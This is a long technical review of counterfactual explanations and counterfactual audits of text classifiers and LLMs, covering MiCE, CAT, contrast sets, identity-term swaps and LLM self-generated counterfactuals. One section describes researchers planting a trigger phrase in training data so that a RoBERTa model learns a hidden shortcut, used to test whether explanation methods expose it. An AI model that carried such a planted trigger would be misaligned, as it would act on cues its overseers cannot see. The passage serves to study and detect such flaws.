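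SNLI edits were much harder to spot. Two thirds of the texts in that test were rewrites, so a classifier could score 66.7% by always answering "rewritten". BERT scored 64.8% for premises and 69.7% for hypotheses.

The IMDB result means that human edits, which researchers often treat as the standard for natural text, differ measurably from ordinary reviews. But an edited review can be detectable and still read naturally. If most horror films in the data have bad reviews, reversing one produces enthusiastic praise for a horror film, and BERT could learn that this combination usually means an edit. A phrase like "who are they kidding?" might instead be a sign of hurried editing. The 77.3% figure doesn't separate these two kinds of clue, and because it comes from a classifier, it doesn't show whether human readers would notice either.

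Conversely, an edit can seem odd to a reader even if BERT can't reliably detect it. In one SNLI pair, the hypothesis is "A tall person on a bike" and the premise describes an exhausted woman cycling in a competition. To make the premise entail the hypothesis, a worker made the competition one "for people above 7 ft". The new label is right, but few people have heard of such a race.

### How MiCE's edits compare with human ones

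Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 IMDB reviews, using only reviews for which the human edit had also flipped their classifier's prediction. MiCE flipped the prediction for all 76. The human edits came from a contrast set by Gardner and colleagues, not from the Mechanical Turk data.

People and MiCE made edits of similar size, changing the equivalent of 14.9% and 17.9% of a review's words. Both also scored close to the ideal fluency of 1, with 1.01 for people and 0.949 for MiCE. The fluency comparison may favour MiCE, because Ross and colleagues used the base version of T5 both to write MiCE's edits and to score fluency, and text from one model is likely to be predictable to another of the same kind.

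The edits differed much more in which words they changed. On average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original words that people changed. Choosing 17.9% of the words at random would have hit about 18% of them, so the overlap is above chance but not by a wide margin. The choice of reviews may have raised the overlap, because the comparison leaves out reviews where the human edit changed the meaning but not the prediction. In those reviews, the classifier is probably relying on words other than the ones people changed.

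Ross and colleagues argue that low overlap with human edits is not necessarily a flaw in MiCE, because MiCE is meant to explain the classifier's behaviour, whereas the human editors were trying to change the correct label. They also suggest that there may be several informative ways to edit the same review.

The Mechanical Turk data support the second point. If two editors change the same number of words, a Jaccard similarity of 25.5% means that each changed about 41% of the words the other changed. This 41% is a more realistic benchmark for MiCE's 29.8% than 100% is, though a rough one because the reviews and editors were different. Much of the gap between MiCE and people could therefore be ordinary variation between editors. The overlap alone can't show how much of the rest arises because the classifier relies on different words than a human reader does.

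### Guessing the label with CAT's help

Chemmengath and colleagues tested whether CAT's edits help people work out what a classifier predicted. They ran two studies with volunteers who had backgrounds in data science, engineering and business analytics. Participants saw a headline from AG News, an edited version and the classifier's label for the edited version. They then guessed the classifier's label for the original, choosing from the four news categories or "Can't tell".

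In one sample question, the headline is "HP Moves Deeper Into Consumer Electronics", and the classifier would have chosen science and technology if the headline had ended in "Energy Consumption" instead. The classifier must therefore have given the original headline a different label, although science and technology would have been a natural guess.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 38 |
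| Methods compared | CAT, CAT without topics, GYC | CAT, CAT without topics, MiCE, MiCE with an untrained editor |
| Headlines per method | 7 | 5 |

In study 1, participants guessed significantly better with either version of CAT than with GYC. In study 2, the two versions of CAT led to similar accuracy. MiCE came much closer to CAT than GYC had, though Chemmengath and colleagues report that CAT still did better. Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, how complete, sufficient, satisfactory and understandable each method's explanations were. They rated CAT noticeably higher than every other method, including CAT without topics.

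Chemmengath and colleagues present the accuracy results as evidence that the topics are useful. The comparison between the two versions of CAT doesn't support this very well, because removing the topics lowered the ratings but made little difference to the guesses. The survey's instructions may have contributed to the higher ratings, since they told participants that one of the explainers provided extra information about topics.

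The studies also had no condition without an explanation, so they can't show that any of the methods helped. People can often guess how a classifier will label a headline just by reading it. The label of the edited version also rules out one of the four categories, which raises the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 33%. One participant noticed this and complained that the survey still offered the eliminated category as an answer. Another wasn't sure whether to guess the article's real category or the classifier's prediction.

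The study also used few headlines. The two published sample questions, one for GYC and one for CAT, use different headlines, so some of the difference between the methods may come from how easy each method's headlines were to classify.

A more basic problem with the task is that someone who wants to know why a classifier labelled a headline "business" already knows the label. An explanation is more useful if it helps that person predict how the classifier will label other headlines.

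### When wrong guesses are the point

In Polyjuice's user study, people also predicted a model's output, but wrong guesses counted in the method's favour. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Wu and colleagues kept the Polyjuice sentences that changed the model's prediction most and found that people could not predict the model's behaviour on them. The researchers concluded that these sentences point to possible weaknesses in the model.

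This is a reasonable way to find surprises. In the example about duplicate questions, most people would expect "suicidal" to matter more than "woman", but only "woman" flipped the prediction. Showing people edits would be of little use if they could already predict the model's response to every one.

It is less clear whether the surprises help people understand the model. Choosing the sentences that change the prediction most makes wrong guesses more likely, so the error rate is a poor measure of how well people would predict the model on ordinary sentences. Being surprised by one sentence also may not improve a person's next guess. To find out, researchers would have to show people some of the sentences with the model's answers, then ask them to predict its answers on new ones.

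### Liking an explanation and predicting the model

Simulatability is a person's ability to predict a model's output on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured it by having participants predict the model's outputs first without explanations and then again after seeing some. The first round provided a baseline that the CAT studies lacked. The study compared five kinds of explanation and collected more than 2,100 responses.

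In the first test, forward simulation, people studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output on new inputs without explanations. In the second, counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its correct label, the model's prediction and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited version of that input. The counterfactual texts were the test questions, not the explanations, so the results show whether people can tell which explanations are helping them, but not how well CAT or MiCE would do.

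People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with counterfactual simulation. Participants gave some of their highest ratings to explanations that combined several methods, but these did not clearly improve their predictions. Explanations based on prototypes, which are typical examples for comparison, did help with counterfactual simulation. On text, however, no method definitively improved both forward and counterfactual simulation. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews this and other work and mentions a similarly disappointing result with images, where highlighting the important regions did not help people predict the answers of a system that answers questions about pictures.

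CAT's topics fit this pattern, since people liked them but guessed about as well without them. High ratings still matter, because people are unlikely to use explanations they find confusing. But ratings alone can't show that participants understood the classifier any better.

### Ratings of LLM-written edits and studies from 2026

In the iFlip study and the comparison of flip judges, people gave preferences or labels for edits written by LLMs. Neither result shows whether the edits helped anyone predict a classifier's output.

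Ratings also depend on which outputs people see. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* compares Polyjuice with an LLM-based method at changing references to sensitive attributes. For each text, Polyjuice wrote 16 candidates, a program filtered and ranked them, and people rated only the best one. If none was valid, the process ran again, up to five times. This is a sensible way to get usable texts, but ratings of the best of at least 16 candidates are weak evidence of the quality of a typical one.

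Recent studies still measure both how much people like explanations and how well they can predict a model's behavior. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares automatic metrics with ratings from 167 people, who judged counterfactual explanations of decisions about tabular data, such as credit risk, on five scales that included how satisfying they were. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether the explanations an LLM gives in words for its answers to yes-or-no questions help people predict its behavior. Its participants were 28 student volunteers, 18 of whom described themselves as very familiar with LLMs. Like the data scientists and engineers in the CAT studies, they may be better at predicting a model's behavior than the general public.

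*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used LLMs in place of human participants. Five LLMs, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8, tried to predict how another LLM would respond to altered prompts. Giving them that LLM's explanation of its original behaviour did not improve their predictions over the transcript alone. After the researchers trained the explaining LLM, its explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate. Many of the trained LLM's confident, specific claims about what would change its behaviour were wrong.

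## Audits of trained classifiers with edited texts

An auditor can learn about a classifier without interpreting an explanation, by editing a text, running the classifier again and comparing the outputs. Some auditors start with edits that change the text's correct label and check whether the prediction changes too. Others start with edits that change the prediction and ask whether the changed words should matter.

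### Contrast sets

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and shares its quirks. In SNLI, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in entailment pairs in either the training or the test data. A classifier can raise its test score by using these words to rule out entailment without comparing the two sentences.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a remedy in which experts, ideally the people who built the dataset, make small changes to texts from the test set that usually alter the correct label. They leave the rest of each text alone, so any misleading quirks remain. They also work without looking at a classifier's output, so that the edits don't target one model's weaknesses. For many datasets, one person can produce 1,000 edited texts in about a week.

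Let C(x) be the original text x together with its edited versions, each with its correct label. Over M such sets, the consistency of a classifier f is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\,[f(x')=y'\ \text{for every}\ (x',y')\in C(x_j)].$$

Consistency is the percentage of sets in which the classifier labels every text correctly. Suppose each set has one positive review and one negative rewrite. A classifier that ignores the edit gives both the same label, so it has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero. Random guessing has the same accuracy but a consistency of 25%.

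Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested models that were at or near the state of the art in 2020. Five of the results, in per cent:

| Dataset and task | Model | Original test set | Edited texts | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Perspectrum (is a statement for or against a claim?) | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
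| MATRES (which event came first?) | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| NLVR2 (is a sentence true of two images?) | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

BERT's consistency on IMDB is close to the minimum that its two accuracies allow (93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0), so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. In nearly every pair it failed, it gave the original and the rewrite the same label, as a model insensitive to the edit would.

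Consistency is harder to compare between datasets because IMDB has one edit per original and BoolQ has nearly five, so a model has more chances to fail on each BoolQ set.

Gardner and colleagues took the tests themselves to check whether the edited texts were harder than the originals. Nobody answered questions they had written. On IMDB they scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edits, so difficulty can't explain BERT's drop of almost ten points. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so those edits were probably somewhat harder.

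### Trained on originals, tested on revisions

Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test with the reviews and sentence pairs that their Mechanical Turk workers rewrote. They trained classifiers only on original texts and tested them on originals and revisions. The table shows percentage accuracy on IMDB originals and then on revisions. The support vector machine (SVM) and naive Bayes classifiers use only word frequencies, and the Bi-LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text in both directions.

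| Classifier | Trained on 1,707 reviews | Trained on 19,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 80.0 / 51.0 | 87.8 / 60.9 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 / 47.3 | 84.3 / 42.8 |
| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 / 55.7 | 86.3 / 68.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 / 82.2 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

BERT loses much less accuracy on revised reviews than the other models do. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that it benefits from its earlier training on a much larger body of text, where patterns peculiar to film reviews may not hold. Training on eleven times as many reviews of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. BERT still scores about five points lower on revisions than on originals, and naive Bayes does worse on revisions than before.

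The SVM's weights help explain the failures. The SVM counted "romantic" and "life" as signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" as signs of a negative one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so they remain in the revised reviews and push the SVM towards the wrong label. An SVM trained only on revisions had the reverse problem. It scored 91.2% on revisions and 58.3% on originals, so revised reviews are not inherently harder to classify.

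Kaushik and colleagues also trained classifiers on reviews without the words that editors had changed. The remaining text is compatible with either label, yet the SVM, naive Bayes and Bi-LSTM classifiers scored between 58% and 60% on complete reviews. BERT scored 49%, no better than guessing. The remaining text may not be entirely irrelevant to the label, though, because editors often disagreed about which words to change.

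BERT does much worse on revised SNLI pairs than on the originals. After training on 1,670 original pairs, it scored 72.2% on originals, 59.5% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.6% on the revised premises. Training on all 500,000 SNLI pairs raised the three scores to 90.4%, 74.3% and 54.3%, but the gap between originals and revised premises grew slightly.

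### When the hypothesis gives away the label

Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM on SNLI hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to determine the labels, and it scored 69.0%. It had learned the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, such as avoiding "sleeping" when writing an entailment. On pairs with revised premises, the same classifier scored 15.4%, less than half the score expected from guessing.

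This number follows almost exactly from how the revisions work. Each original pair has two revised premises, one for each of the other labels, and the hypothesis stays the same. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis must give all three pairs the same label. If that label is right for the original, it is wrong for both revisions. If it is wrong for the original, it is right for exactly one of the revisions. With an accuracy of a on the originals, the accuracy on the revisions is therefore

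$$\frac{1-a}{2},$$

and an a of 0.69 gives 15.5%.

By the same formula, if BERT had read only the hypotheses to reach its 90.4% on the originals, it would have scored about 5% on revised premises. It scored 54.3%, so it must use the premise a good deal. Some of the drop from 90.4% to 54.3% may be because the revised premises are difficult, since BERT scored only 66.3% on new ones even after training on 3,300 pairs with revised premises.

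A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset allows a shortcut, not that a classifier given both sentences uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly and edited the premise or other context so that the correct label changed. A RoBERTa model trained on complete inputs often predicted the new label, even though the hypothesis still pointed to the old one.

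That study covered one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and to models that learn from examples in a prompt. It found that some models still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

### Larger and more recent models

Most of these results come from BERT-era models. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) repeats many of the tests with 19 fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters. For each set of edited texts, it reports the best score among models that scored at least 85% on the ordinary test set.

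| Edited texts | Best score | Points below the same model's ordinary score |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, revisions by Mechanical Turk workers | 94.5% | 2.1 |
| IMDB, contrast set | 95.7% | 0.3 |
| SNLI, revisions by Mechanical Turk workers | 82.9% | 9.2 |
| BoolQ, contrast set | 79.3% | 9.9 |

By 2023, then, the best sentiment classifiers had almost no trouble with edited reviews, while inference and reading comprehension still caused problems.

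Gupta and colleagues also gave contrast sets to Flan-T5-11B, a model trained to follow instructions, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Its consistency was low on every dataset except IMDB, and asking it to reason step by step did not help on any dataset. The newer Llama 2 and Tülu 2 were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average. The paper compares consistency with accuracy on the originals, which exaggerates the problem a little, because a model that is right 90% of the time and makes its errors independently would get only 81% of pairs completely right.

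Evidence on newer LLMs is thinner. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions without changing the answers. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also answered more consistently (correlation 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because a weak model can give the same wrong answer every time. The study didn't test whether models respond correctly to edits that change the answer.

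Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built a contrast set for detecting misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In some pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. The slur appears equally often under both labels, so a rule that looks only for slurs is right half the time on these pairs. The best of five simple classifiers labelled 85% of texts correctly, but got both texts right in only 71% of the 163 pairs. On the pairs with slurs, the best classifier correctly labelled all 72 sentences condemning a slur but missed 14 of the 72 abusive ones.

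An unnamed frontier LLM got a perfect score. This is weak evidence that such models have solved the problem, because a program generated the sentences from templates. Yadav and Bhardwaj also call the LLM an "author-model ceiling", which suggests that it may have helped to write the test. Some of the labels are also debatable. The running example of abuse translates as "She was called" followed by the slur, which many readers would take as a report of abuse rather than abuse itself, yet the LLM gave the benchmark's label even there.

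### Words that MiCE edits too often

Prediction-flipping edits point to particular words that may mislead a classifier, whereas label-flipping tests often show only that it fails. While reading MiCE's edits, Ross and colleagues noticed that their IMDB classifier, which was 95.9% accurate, seemed to depend on numerical ratings. They then looked for words that MiCE edits more often than their frequency would predict.

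They used only the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review, since a small edit is more likely to expose a simple shortcut. For each token t that occurred at least ten times, they compared its share of all removals, $p_r(t)$, and of all insertions, $p_i(t)$, with its share of all the tokens in the reviews, p(t):

$$\frac{p_r(t)}{p(t)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{p_i(t)}{p(t)}.$$

Suppose "4/10" makes up one token in 10,000 but one removal in 100. Its removal ratio is 100. If "the" makes up 5% of tokens and 1% of removals, its ratio is only 0.2, although MiCE removes both equally often. The ratio keeps common words from dominating the list. These tokens had the highest ratios:

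| Target label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the 20 entries are numbers. Most of the rest are words that a human editor might also have changed. In the review where changing 7/10 to 4/10 was enough to make the prediction negative, the edited text still praised the actors' "outstanding" abilities and "a fun, stylized movie".

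The words MiCE removes are better evidence about the classifier than the words it inserts, because the classifier's gradients determine which words MiCE masks, while a T5 model trained on labelled IMDB reviews writes the replacements. T5 could insert "10" because it has learned that high ratings go with positive reviews, although the edit still has to change the classifier's prediction.

The ratios also don't measure how many predictions depend on a rating. A rare token can have a very high ratio after a handful of edits, and reviews whose predictions flip after a tiny change are probably the ones where a rating matters most.

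MiCE can also help explain a single wrong answer. In one RACE passage, Mark takes his first ride in George's small plane, which does tricks in the air. Afterwards he jokes nervously about "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up in the plane, the classifier answered "twice". MiCE changed the answer to "only once" with edits to the joke that included replacing "trips" with "tricks". Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not understand non-literal language. It could also have matched "two trips" with "twice", and a developer would need to test more jokes and passages to tell which explanation is right.

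### Swapping identity terms

An auditor who suspects certain words can change them directly. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) did this in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* with a toxicity classifier trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. An earlier study had traced this kind of error to training data in which words such as "gay" appear relatively often in toxic comments.

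To measure unequal treatment, Garg and colleagues swap identity terms and average the change in the predicted probability. If Φ(x) is the set of swapped versions of x, the gap is

$$\frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x'\in\Phi(x)}|f(x)-f(x')|.$$

The classifier gave the same sentence a toxicity of 0.98 with "gay", 0.02 with "straight", 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". The gap for "gay" is the average difference between its score and the other four, (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94)/4, or 0.78. The average gap over short non-toxic comments from another forum was 0.14.

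A classifier with a small gap can still be wrong. One remedy replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, which brings the gap for those terms to zero. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then both get a toxicity score of 0.61, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels both toxic. The placeholder also barely changed the gap for terms not on the list (0.090 compared with 0.091), so an audit restricted to the listed terms would have missed the remaining gap.

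Some swaps should change the prediction. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult online, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among non-toxic comments, so they concentrated on non-toxic comments. They also trained a classifier with a penalty for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently. It missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 comments and none of the 20 were asymmetric, meaning that the identity term was part of what made them toxic.

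### Changing words that should not matter

In *NoMatterXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2025) automate the search for edits that don't change the prediction. They call the results alterfactuals, such as "no matter what the person's gender, the comment is still toxic". Their program ranks words by how much removing each one lowers the probability of the predicted label, and starts with the least important. It replaces a word with an opposite, such as "he" with "she", from GPT-3.5 or ConceptNet, a database of how words relate. It keeps the change if the label stays the same, the probability moves by no more than five percentage points and the new text has a similar meaning.

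With BERT-type classifiers and four datasets, the program found at least one such edit for 68% to 96% of texts. These rates measure how well the search works and provide little evidence about bias, because the program tries the least important words first and discards any change that affects the prediction. A classifier could react strongly to gender and still pass because of some other word.

Some of the published edits also change more than they should. One changes "incoherent" to "coherent" in "Your comment makes no sense and is incoherent". Another changes "silly" to "mature". If the classifier's output stays the same after an insult becomes a compliment, the classifier may be missing an important change in meaning.

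The result is more informative when the edits are restricted to gender words, because the success rate then fell as a separate measure of gender bias rose, with a correlation of −0.74. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues also told people how often each of two classifiers' decisions stayed the same after such edits, and asked which classifier was less biased. People chose correctly more often than chance in all three comparisons. They could do this by comparing two percentages, so the study supports reporting a summary of many edits but doesn't test whether the edited texts themselves are helpful.

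### From one flip to a general rule

The rating example shows that the prediction for one review depended on its rating. It doesn't show whether the classifier always follows the rating or uses it only when the rest of the review is lukewarm. To find out, an auditor could collect every review with a rating, change only the rating, and count how many predictions flip. If 90% flip, the classifier relies mostly on the rating, but if 10% flip, the rating probably matters only in close cases. The auditor could also reverse the sentiment of the text, keep the rating, and check whether the predictions flip.

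Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. Errors in an audit show that a classifier departs from the correct labels near a text, but a perfect score can't confirm that it would label all the other possible edits correctly, because nobody can try them all.

Even if a classifier clearly relies on a film's rating, this may not be a mistake, because a careful person would use the rating too. But a classifier that has learned to treat "4" as a bad sign could misread a review that awards 4 out of 4, and one that has learned to ignore the text in favour of the score may do badly on reviews without scores. Whether the reliance is harmful depends on the texts the classifier will be used on, so no edit to an IMDB review can settle the question.

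Researchers also can't tell how many features an audit of an ordinary classifier missed, because nobody knows every feature the classifier uses. The classifier's reliance on ratings is a plausible explanation for MiCE's edits, but it may also use features that MiCE missed. To check for missed features, researchers need a classifier in which they have planted a feature themselves.

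## Controlled tests of whether a counterfactual gives the model's real reasons

### A phrase planted in the training data

Ross and colleagues planted a feature of this kind to test MiCE. In 10% of the training questions in RACE, a multiple-choice reading dataset, they put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" in front of the sentence containing the correct answer. They then trained a RoBERTa classifier on the altered data. The classifier could do well on the altered questions by choosing the answer closest to the phrase.

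The altered classifier scored 84% on the test set, the same as one trained on the original data, so a developer could not have told from accuracy which one had the bug. When Ross and colleagues ran MiCE on the altered classifier, 17.2% of the edits contained the phrase. In one test question, the passage states that all four of a man's children went to Peking University. MiCE kept that statement and added "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", which changed the classifier's answer from "All" to "Three".

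A method that only highlights words would have missed this bug, because the phrase was not in the original passage.

The result is encouraging, but the test has gaps. The edit about the children adds both the phrase and the word "three", and either could have caused the flip. The test also lacks a figure for how often MiCE writes the phrase when it edits passages for the unaltered classifier. MiCE's editor normally learns from the same texts as the classifier, so it may have encountered the phrase in one passage in ten and learned to write it. Running the same editor against both classifiers would show whether it writes the phrase regardless of the classifier.

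Ross and colleagues also don't report how strongly the altered classifier relied on the phrase. They could have measured this by putting the phrase in front of a wrong answer, changing nothing else, and counting how often the prediction changed. Without that number, 17.2% is hard to judge. It might be low because MiCE missed the bug in many passages, or because other small edits worked just as well.

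### Human edits as a reference

Planting a bug tells researchers that a feature should matter, but not by how much. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark of short restaurant reviews, to measure the size of an effect. People edit one aspect of a review, such as the service, and leave the others alone. If f(x) is the classifier's output for the original review and f(x′) its output for the human edit, the reference effect of that change is

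$$f(x')-f(x).$$

An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the human edit. Suppose a classifier gives "Superb pasta, but the waiter ignored us" a 0.55 probability of being positive, and a person changes "ignored" to "charmed", which raises the probability to 0.95. The effect of the service is then 0.40. A method that estimates 0.10 has an error of 0.30, even if its explanation sounds convincing.

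The reference depends on the editor. Another person might have written that the waiter "apologised to" the diners, which would probably have a smaller effect. In the Mechanical Turk study, two people rarely edited a review in the same way. But each effect is measured on the classifier rather than based on someone's opinion about which words should matter.

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat et al., 2023) describes cheaper substitutes for the human edit. One is to have an LLM rewrite the chosen aspect. Another is matching, which finds an existing review that is similar to the original except in that aspect. Matching doesn't need an LLM to write anything when the user asks for an explanation, and it always returns a real review. However, two real reviews with different opinions of the service will usually differ in other ways too, which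 can distort the estimate.

### Changing the representation instead of the words

Some changes are hard to make by editing the text. For example, if a text indicates a person's gender only through many small hints, an editor may not be able to change them all without changing the story. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, avoid this problem by changing the vector that an encoder such as BERT computes from the text, rather than the text itself.

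They first find the part of the vector that carries the attribute. For an attribute with two values, such as two genders, this is the direction of the line between the average vectors of the two groups. They split each vector x into $x^{\parallel}$, the part along that line, and $x^{\perp}$, everything else. A linear classifier that sees only $x^{\perp}$ can predict the attribute no better than one that gives every text the same answer. To change the attribute to z, they keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace the other part with

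$$x^{\parallel}_{Z\leftarrow z}=W(z)\,x^{\perp}+b(z),$$

where W(z) and b(z) come from a linear regression on texts that really have the value z. In other words, the method asks what $x^{\parallel}$ usually looks like in texts that have the new value and are otherwise similar.

For example, suppose each vector has two numbers, and a text about a man has $x^{\perp}=2$ and $x^{\parallel}=-1$. If the regression for texts about women is $x^{\parallel}=0.5\,x^{\perp}+1$, the counterfactual vector has $x^{\perp}=2$ and $x^{\parallel}=2$. The target classifier then labels both vectors, and different labels suggest that it uses gender. The calculation takes little time, and for an attribute with k values it changes only k − 1 of the vector's hundreds of dimensions.

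Lemberger and Saillenfest built a synthetic dataset, EEEC+, to check the method. They could edit its texts directly, so they had a true counterfactual for each one. They could then compare the classifier's prediction for the encoded counterfactual with its prediction for the calculated vector. If the method is good, the two predictions should rarely disagree. They also made the same comparison on a more realistic dataset.

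The method has a sound basis in causal theory if strong assumptions hold. Lemberger and Saillenfest show that if the vectors follow a normal distribution for each value of the attribute, the new vector is the average counterfactual in Judea Pearl's formal framework for causal reasoning. They also assume that the relevant information is linear. A neural classifier might find traces of gender in $x^{\perp}$ that a linear one can't, and the method would miss the neural classifier's reliance on them.

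Correlated features also cause problems. If the texts about women are also angrier, the line between the two averages will partly represent anger. Researchers can avoid this in synthetic data by controlling how often each combination appears, but ordinary text usually contains such correlations. The method also gives the user only a vector and a new prediction, with no edited sentence to read.

### Asking an LLM for its own counterfactual

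All these methods work from outside the model, but a user can also ask an LLM directly what would have changed its answer. This produces a self-generated counterfactual, which the LLM can label in a new conversation to test whether the answer changes. Checking whether the edit was the smallest possible is much harder, because nobody can try every possible text.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible by using inputs with only a few features. They put rows of a table into sentences, such as a person's age and education, and had the LLM label every possible row. The three sets were:

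- **Income:** 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 people. Does the person earn more than $50,000?
- **House prices:** floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, or 1,600 houses. Does the house cost more than $1.5 million?
- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, or 1,936 patients. Does the patient have heart disease?

The LLM's answers don't have to be right, because the aim is to explain the answers it gives. Once the researchers have the LLM's answer for every row, they can look up whether a self-generated counterfactual changes the answer and find the closest row that does.

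To measure distance, they divide the change in each feature by that feature's range and average the results. With p features, the distance between rows z and z′ is

$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)}.$$

The excess distance is how much further the LLM went than it needed to:

$$d(z,z')-d(z,z_{\min}),$$

where $z_{\min}$ is the closest row with the other answer. Suppose an LLM puts a 30-year-old with an associate's degree below $50,000, and would have changed its answer at age 34. Ages run from 17 to 96, so the smallest edit has a distance of (4/79)/2, or about 0.03. If the LLM proposes a 45-year-old with a bachelor's degree, one level higher, the distance is (15/79 + 1/23)/2, or about 0.12. The excess distance is 0.09.

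Mayne and colleagues tested seven LLMs from 2024 and 2025 with two prompts. In the open prompt, they asked for a revision that would change the answer. In the minimal prompt, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained how to calculate the distance, and said that the result should fall just across the LLM's decision boundary, the line between rows with different answers. The table shows averages over the seven LLMs for validity, excess distance among valid edits, and exact matches, which are the smallest edits that change the answer.

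| Data | Open prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% / 0.13 / 8.5% | 36.3% / 0.02 / 18.1% |
| House prices | 95.6% / 0.36 / 0.04% | 19.6% / 0.03 / 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 97.9% / 0.36 / 0.1% | 27.1% / 0.02 / 14.4% |

With the open prompt, the edits nearly always changed the LLM's answer as intended but were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked to revise a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Anyone could have guessed that this edit would change the answer, so it gives the user no information about the point at which the LLM's answer changes.

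With the minimal prompt, most edits were too small to change the answer. Over all three datasets, the share of edits that exactly matched the best one rose from 2.9% to 14.9%. When a small edit did work, it was the smallest possible one about half the time. This may be due more to the original row than to the LLM, because a small edit works only if the row was already near the decision boundary. The excess distances for the two prompts therefore come from different rows, and the minimal prompt's figures probably include more of the easy ones.

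The individual results for the minimal prompt vary a lot. Each cell gives validity and then exact matches, in per cent.

| LLM | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.0 / 31.5 | 14.8 / 9.9 | 31.6 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.2 / 8.8 | 10.3 / 7.3 | 25.3 / 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 10.5 / 3.9 | 12.8 / 11.6 | 33.7 / 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10.3 / 4.2 | 21.4 / 13.2 | 25.5 / 17.3 |
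| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.1 / 20.7 | 18.4 / 9.5 | 23.1 / 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5 / 31.1 | 19.3 / 11.2 | 19.2 / 10.3 |
| o3 | 49.6 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 23.9 | 31.8 / 17.5 |

More capable LLMs did not reliably do better. Gemma 2, one of the weakest, had more exact matches on income than any other model. The three models trained to reason at length before answering (o3 and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1) had no consistent advantage either.

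### Why the small edits fail

One possible explanation is that an LLM has no stable decision boundary. To test this, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and had Llama 3.3 label every row under each wording. The answers varied only near the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings.

Trouble with the arithmetic could also explain some of the failures, but not all of them. In a separate test, the LLMs had to say which of four houses was closest to a given one. The reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time and the others 58% to 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. o3 did best on this test, with no mistakes in 1,000 trials, yet most of its small edits failed.

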